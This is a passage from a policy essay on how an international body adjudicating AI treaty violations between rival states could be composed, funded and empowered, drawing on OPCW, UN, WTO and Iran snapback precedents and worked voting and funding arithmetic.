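However, an alarm does not have to lead to a finding of a violation. In 2017 Syria reported that the Islamic State group had attacked another armed group with toxic chemicals. The OPCW found no reasonable grounds to conclude that anyone had used chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW: No Grounds ISIS’ 2017 Attack in Syria Involved Chemicals*. An AI body could also protect its reputation by checking allegations before ruling on them, but every check would add to the delay.

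### Companies, experts and ageing rules

Three difficulties are largely specific to AI. The first is that private companies hold much of the evidence and can often decide what outsiders learn about it. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published charts that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November, the oldest of which was by then at least three months old. The November model scored well above the company's best public one, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan notes that AI developers rarely share this kind of data.

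Some companies are becoming more open to outside evaluation. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. An international inspectorate could build on this arrangement. But evaluators who depend on a company's invitation may hesitate to embarrass it, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) cautions that access alone does not guarantee useful results.

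Experts' ties to AI companies could lead to capture, in which the parties a body judges come to steer its decisions. Many of the people best able to judge large training runs have worked for the companies that carry them out. They may own shares in those companies or hope to work there again.

Private investors valued Anthropic and OpenAI at nearly $1 trillion each in September 2026, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026). An engineer who owned 0.001 per cent of such a company would hold about $10 million in shares and would lose $500,000 if an adverse finding cut the company's value by 5 per cent. The engineer could also profit from a finding against a competitor.

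Capture ranks low because the sixteen disputes include only one clear example, the American use of UNSCOM for spying, and none involving a company. The absence of company cases is only weakly reassuring, since companies held little of the evidence in most of those disputes. Baker and colleagues cite reports that leading AI companies suppressed whistleblowers. They also write that technology lobbyists appear to have dissuaded the US Congress from regulating by arguing that strict safety rules would give America's lead to China.

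Neither example involves an inspectorate, but the lobbying shows how a company can present its own interest as its country's. An expert who favoured A's largest AI company might believe that this was good for A. To B, capture by the company would look much like capture by A's government.

The rules would also become outdated while the adjudicator was applying them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing needed to match an existing level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. An older study of the years 2012 to 2023, which covered only the first stage of training, put the factor at 3. The new range is wide, and matching an existing model is easier than building the first one of its kind.

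Even if the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of only 16 a year, a capability that required 10^26 operations when A made its accusation would require about 10^25 ten months later. An adjudicator as quick as the IAEA was with North Korea would then be ruling on a limit that no longer prevented developers from reaching that capability.

Limits based on test scores would have a similar problem, because most AI benchmarks become too easy within years or even months, as Ho and colleagues point out. The parties could update either kind of limit only if they agreed on the change. Wasil and colleagues report that critics accuse Russia of blocking updates to the export-control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that decides by consensus. A party that benefited from an outdated AI threshold could also block an update without breaking any rule.

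## How should the body be composed, funded and empowered?

The parties to an AI agreement could prevent some of these failures by deciding, before any dispute begins, who sits on the adjudicating panel, who pays for it and what it can do without their permission.

### Who votes?

On a mixed panel, like those in arbitration, A and B would each appoint some members, and neutral members would decide the case when those appointees disagreed. If A and B each appointed half the panel, it would probably split evenly on every serious accusation. A panel made up only of neutral experts would require A and B to agree first on who is neutral, and neither would have an appointee of its own.

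Suppose A accuses B. A's appointee always votes that B is guilty, B's appointee always votes that B is innocent, and each neutral member independently gets the answer right 80 per cent of the time. With one appointee each and one neutral, the appointees cancel out and the panel is right 80 per cent of the time. With three neutrals, a majority of the five members is right whenever at least two of the neutrals are, and the chance of that is

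0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90.

The voting rule matters at least as much as the number of neutrals.

| Panel | Votes needed to find a violation | Chance of finding against a guilty B | Chance of finding against an innocent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One appointee each, one neutral | 2 of 3 | 80% | 20% |
| One appointee each, three neutrals | 3 of 5 | 90% | 10% |
| One appointee each, three neutrals | 4 of 5 | 51% | Under 1% |
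| One appointee each, five neutrals | 4 of 7 | 94% | 6% |
| One appointee each, five neutrals | 5 of 7 | 74% | Under 1% |
| Any of these panels | All | 0% | 0% |

Under a consensus rule, B's appointee blocks every finding against B, however good the neutral members are. A seven-member panel that needs five votes for a finding seems a reasonable compromise. It would miss about a quarter of the violations brought before it, but A could return with better evidence, whereas a false conviction could permanently end B's trust in the panel.

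These figures assume that the two appointees want opposite results. If A and B held permanent seats and both wanted to stop a project in State C, they would need only one of the three neutral members to err to have a majority. C would then lose 49 per cent of the time even if it were innocent. The parties to each dispute should therefore fill the appointed seats, so that C appoints a member when it is accused.

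The neutrals' mistakes may not be independent either. If all three rely on the same analysis of B's power use, they will be right or wrong together, and the panel's accuracy falls back to 80 per cent.

A shared bias would be worse. Suppose the neutrals all come from countries that distrust B, and each recognises B's innocence only 40 per cent of the time. A panel with one neutral clears an innocent B in 40 per cent of cases, a panel with three in 35 per cent, and a panel with five in 32 per cent. Adding neutrals makes the panel less accurate because majority voting amplifies the error most of them share. Such a bias could easily arise, since judges at the International Court of Justice have tended to favour states that resemble their own.

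A and B could guard against a shared bias when the parties choose the neutrals. All the parties might approve a list of 40 people in advance and let A and B each strike off a fixed number. A lottery would then fill each panel from the remaining names. If everyone on the list served until a successor took over, neither A nor B could empty it by blocking appointments, as the United States did at the World Trade Organization.

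A's and B's appointees would add little to the panel's accuracy, but they could make its findings easier to believe. National judges sometimes vote against their own governments. Suppose observers think a charge against B is as likely to be true as false, and expect B's appointee to vote against B 15 per cent of the time if B is guilty and 1 per cent of the time if it is innocent. Such a vote would then raise their estimate of the probability that B is guilty from 50 per cent to about 94 per cent.

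### Could middle powers host or judge?

Many of the neutrals would probably come from middle powers, which have some wealth and diplomatic weight but far less computing power than the United States or China. A middle power could also host the equipment.

Harack and colleagues suggest that a third state or an international institution could host a mutually verified data centre, which two rival states would help to guard. Nothing would normally enter or leave unless both rivals agreed, and each might keep the right to wipe the computers' memory if it feared an attack. The host would gain little power over the rivals, especially if several countries had such centres, because no host could then threaten to shut down the only one.

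B could also abuse its right to wipe the memory by destroying evidence when a check was going badly and then claiming it had feared a raid. The agreement could reduce this risk by requiring B to keep a sealed copy of its records at home and to repeat the check within days.

Switzerland has offered Geneva as a venue for talks on AI. American and Chinese officials held their first official dialogue on AI there in May 2024 (Camp and Bachman, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2025). The city will host the next global AI summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). President Guy Parmelin called Geneva "the epicentre of multilateralism" when he announced the summit (Digital Watch, *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*, 2026). His government has also approved 269 million francs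 to strengthen the city's international role (Digital Watch, *Welcome address*).

But none of these Swiss plans includes an inspectorate, and hosting a summit is much less risky than hosting inspectors who might accuse the United States or China of cheating.

Singapore also tries to stay on good terms with both the United States and China. On a trip to China in November 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore wanted to remain open to American, Chinese and other foreign technologies (Yew 2026, *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*). During the trip, Singapore and China agreed to deepen their cooperation on AI.

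That month the United States announced restrictions on shipments of advanced AI chips to data centres in five countries, including Singapore, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Washington also put Singapore on a list of countries with a "higher-than-normal" risk of chip diversion to China. Yet a senior American official, Jacob Helberg, presented Singapore as a benchmark for trusted data centres. Under the restrictions, the United States could delay a neutral data centre in Singapore by withholding the chips, unless the agreement exempted them from export controls.

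Gideon Rachman is sceptical of middle powers in general, arguing in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Such dependence would matter more for a judge than for a host, which mainly has to keep a building secure, because the United States or China could punish a judge's country for a vote it disliked.

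A partly secret ballot would protect neutral judges from this pressure. The panel could publish how each of the two appointees voted but only the vote totals for the neutrals. Unless the neutrals were unanimous, B would not know which of them had voted against it.

### Who pays?

Compulsory dues look like the best way to fund an adjudicator, because no country can choose how its payment is spent. The UN sets each member's dues by a formula based on national income and other economic data. The United States owes 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget and China 20 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026). But the UN has no quick way to make a large member pay.

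Only 145 of the UN's 193 members had paid their 2025 dues in full with less than five weeks of the year left (UN News, 2025). The UN collected 76.7 per cent of its assessed contributions for 2025 and ended the year with a record $1.56 billion outstanding (The National, 2026). In a letter of 28 January 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse" (CTV News, *Guterres warns of UN's imminent financial collapse*).

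The Trump administration paid the United Nations nothing in 2025 and demanded sweeping reforms in return for its support. In August 2026 it planned to pay $850 million of the roughly $5 billion it owed (Associated Press, *US to pay $850 million of $5 billion owed to United Nations*, 2026). On 30 September the United States still owed $1.31 billion to the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping (Congressional Research Service). China has also paid late. At a UN budget meeting in May, officials put its debt at $429 million (United Nations).

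The UN's own accounting rules made the shortage worse by requiring it to credit unspent money to its members, even when the money was unspent because members had never paid it. In mid-2026 the General Assembly suspended this practice for four years, but Human Rights Watch expects the crisis to continue until the two largest contributors pay in full and on time (*UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China*, 2026). The UN cut its 2026 budget by 15 per cent and its staff by 19 per cent (Congressional Research Service, *The United States and United Nations Reform*).

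The penalty for not paying is also slow. A country loses its vote in the General Assembly only when its arrears reach two years' worth of dues, according to CSIS's *What Is the U.S. Posture Toward the United Nations?* In two years, B could complete seven training runs of 100 days each. An AI agreement could suspend a country's right to bring cases once its payment is 90 days late, while still requiring it to admit inspectors.

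A cash reserve would probably protect the body better than a penalty. If A and B together owed 42 per cent of the budget and both stopped paying, a reserve equal to one year's spending would cover the shortfall for about 2.4 years.

Voluntary contributions would be a poor substitute for dues. They provide nearly three-quarters of the UN's funding, and governments increasingly earmark them for particular activities, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026). If state A paid for analysts to study satellite images of state B, and nobody paid for anyone to study A, the overall picture would favour A even if every report were accurate.

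Companies could instead pay an annual fee for each advanced chip they register. A yearly budget of $200 million spread over 10 million chips would require a fee of $20 per chip, which is trivial compared with the chip's price. But an inspectorate funded by these fees would lose income if the number of chips fell. If the fees followed each country's share of computing power, American companies would also pay about five times as much as Chinese ones, and China could object that American companies were paying the judges.

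Income from an endowment would be the hardest kind of funding for a government to withhold. At a return of 4 per cent a year after inflation, it would take an endowment of $5 billion to provide $200 million a year. Governments that resist paying annual dues may refuse to pay 25 years' worth at once. A government could also freeze any part of the endowment held in its banks, so the body would have to spread the money across several countries.

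The parties could endow only the court, which would cost far less than the inspections. A court with a budget of $20 million a year would need an endowment of $500 million. Dues paid a year in advance could cover the inspections.

### Staff and their next jobs

Secondment would bring in skilled engineers quickly, but it made UNSCOM easier to use for spying. The body could reduce that risk by, for example, having seconded engineers help design sensors while its own employees visit sites and write the reports.

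Those employees would need good pay, though the body could hardly match what AI companies offer. It could offer interesting work and secure contracts lasting a few years. It should also require them to sell any shares in AI companies before they start, because even a high salary would not remove that conflict of interest.

Assessors' future jobs create a similar conflict. Harack and colleagues suggest that people who have examined secret material might have to stay away from governments and major AI companies for several years. At the extreme, they might have to live and work in places without outside network connections, though Harack and colleagues think this would usually be unworkable. Another suggestion is to show assessors the most sensitive material early in their term, so that they can do other work while the restrictions last.

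If the body paid people during such a ban, it would lose fewer good candidates. Suppose it employs 300 inspectors for five years each, so that 60 leave every year, and then pays each of them $150,000 a year for two years. It would be paying 120 former inspectors at a time, which would cost $18 million a year, or 9 per cent of a $200 million budget. However, a ban on government work could restrict inspectors from some countries more than others, because in some countries the state runs most of the universities and laboratories where they might want to work.

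### Opening a case and publishing the answer

If governments alone could open a case, many violations might never reach the panel. A country that exports heavily to a suspected violator has reason to keep quiet, and governments have been reluctant to request challenge inspections for chemical weapons. The body's own inspectors should also be able to open a case. To discourage harassment, the panel could suspend a state's right to open cases if that state repeatedly brought baseless charges.

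A direct warning could come first, through a channel like the one the United States and China agreed to open for AI incidents. B would then have a day or two to explain before the formal case began.

No panel could force its way into a data centre guarded by B's soldiers, but the agreement could let an inspection requested by A go ahead unless B's friends won a vote to stop it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. On a 40-member council, B would need 30 votes to block an inspection.

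The panel should also publish its findings on a fixed date without needing anyone's approval. It could rule within ten days on a simple question, such as whether B had declared the building, and take longer to determine what the chips had computed. The draft by Scher and colleagues reserves the full evidence for the United States and China, but the other parties would need at least the reasons for the decision, any dissent and a summary of the evidence.

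### Penalties that nobody can veto

The UN sanctions on Iran show how a penalty can take effect without a vote in its favour. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The Security Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231, and the negotiators added a "snapback" procedure that could restore the sanctions without risk of a veto. All 15 Council members, including Russia and China, supported the resolution, according to *United Nations Security Council Resolution 2231*.

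If a country in the deal believed Iran was seriously breaking its commitments, it could first take the matter to a joint commission, which had up to 35 days to resolve it. The country could then notify the Security Council. This started a 30-day period, as Security Council Report (2025), a research organisation, explains. The sanctions returned automatically unless the Council voted within that period to keep them lifted.

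The snapback resembled the WTO's reverse consensus but was even easier to trigger, since one permanent member's veto was enough to bring the sanctions back. The two stages could take at most 65 days, less than a 100-day training run.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom began the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to continue sanctions relief received four of the nine votes it needed, from Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan (Mishra, 2025). Russia and China then proposed a six-month delay, which also received four votes, with nine against and two abstentions (Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025)). The sanctions returned on 27 September.

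Russia and China refused to recognise the result, and in June 2026 they were still telling the Council that nobody had validly triggered the snapback (United Nations, *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*). According to a letter in the UN's records, the process had to begin with a referral to the deal's dispute procedure (United Nations, 2025). The United Kingdom replied that resolution 2231 required only a notification (United Nations). Russia also says that the resolution expired on 18 October 2025 (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026).

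The snapback had also restored a committee to oversee the sanctions and a panel of experts to monitor them. But the Council never approved the experts Guterres proposed, and on 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate. The American representative said the experts would have exposed prohibited cooperation between Iran and its partners. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) also reports that France is considering a monitoring team of Western governments instead. Russia and China could not veto such a team, but Iran would have good reason to call it biased.

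The sanctions returned on schedule because nobody had to approve them, but the monitoring failed because it still needed ordinary votes. An automatic penalty in an AI agreement would therefore need staff and money that are just as hard to block.

The snapback also let a single country start the process if it believed Iran had broken the deal, even if no independent body agreed. An AI agreement should avoid this flaw. If the panel's finding triggered the process instead, exports of AI chips to B could stop 30 days later unless two-thirds of the other parties voted to continue them. Countries friendly to B could still ignore the embargo, as Russia and China have ignored the sanctions on Iran.

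A deposit would depend less on their cooperation. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could place some of their computing power in neutral data centres, so that they would lose access to it if they left the agreement. The agreement could also let the panel suspend access after a violation. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal had a similar advantage because Americans who won their claims were paid from an account.

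Suppose B would gain 10 units from a violation, and inspectors would detect it 60 per cent of the time. If the panel ruled against B in 74 per cent of detected violations, B would face a 44 per cent chance of losing its deposit. The deposit would deter B only if it was worth more than 10 / 0.44, or about 23 units. The host would also have to refuse to return the computers, which may be hard for a small country.

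### Would the great powers join?

Critics of such a strong body can argue that the United States and China would never join one they could not block. Recent American policy supports this argument. In January 2026 President Trump told his agencies to stop taking part in or funding 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN entities, according to the Congressional Research Service. Camp and Bachman write that the United States and China also disagree about how far the UN should set and oversee AI rules.

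The worry also has a precedent in Soviet objections to on-site inspections, which held up arms control, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The paper considers an AI agency of American allies more likely than one that includes China, citing the rivalry between the two countries, Chinese objections to American chip controls, and Western fears of Chinese espionage. An agency of allies might be easy to create, but it could not inspect China's data centres, and China would have little reason to believe its findings.

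However, great powers have joined bodies that could rule against them. The United States and China both accepted the WTO's binding rulings, although the United States later disabled its appeals process. Both also belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which neither has a veto. Russia and China accepted the snapback too, but this is weaker evidence because the target was Iran.

A and B could also keep some less damaging vetoes. Each could block a change in the compute threshold or strike names from the list of neutral judges, but neither could block a finding once a case had begun. A government that disliked a finding could still leave the agreement, but it would have to do so publicly and might lose its deposit. If it could veto the finding, it could stay in the agreement and cheat while still benefiting from the other side's restraint.

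The parties may have to accept a less powerful body to get both A and B to join. The figures below are invented to illustrate this trade-off.

| Body | Chance that A and B both join | Share of violations it deals with if they do | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings and penalties that nobody can veto | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Findings that nobody can veto, but governments choose the penalties | 50% | 45% | 22.5% |
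| A veto over findings | 70% | 10% | 7% |

With these numbers, the body that can publish findings but not impose penalties does best. The strongest body would be better only if the chance of both powers joining it were above 28 per cent. The veto option scores low, and the case for it is weaker still, because other governments might mistake the absence of a finding for proof that B had complied.

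The parties could agree at the outset to expand the body's powers later. It could start by publishing findings, with automatic penalties beginning three years later unless both A and B voted to cancel them. Either power could still leave the agreement before then, but neither could block the penalties alone while staying in it.
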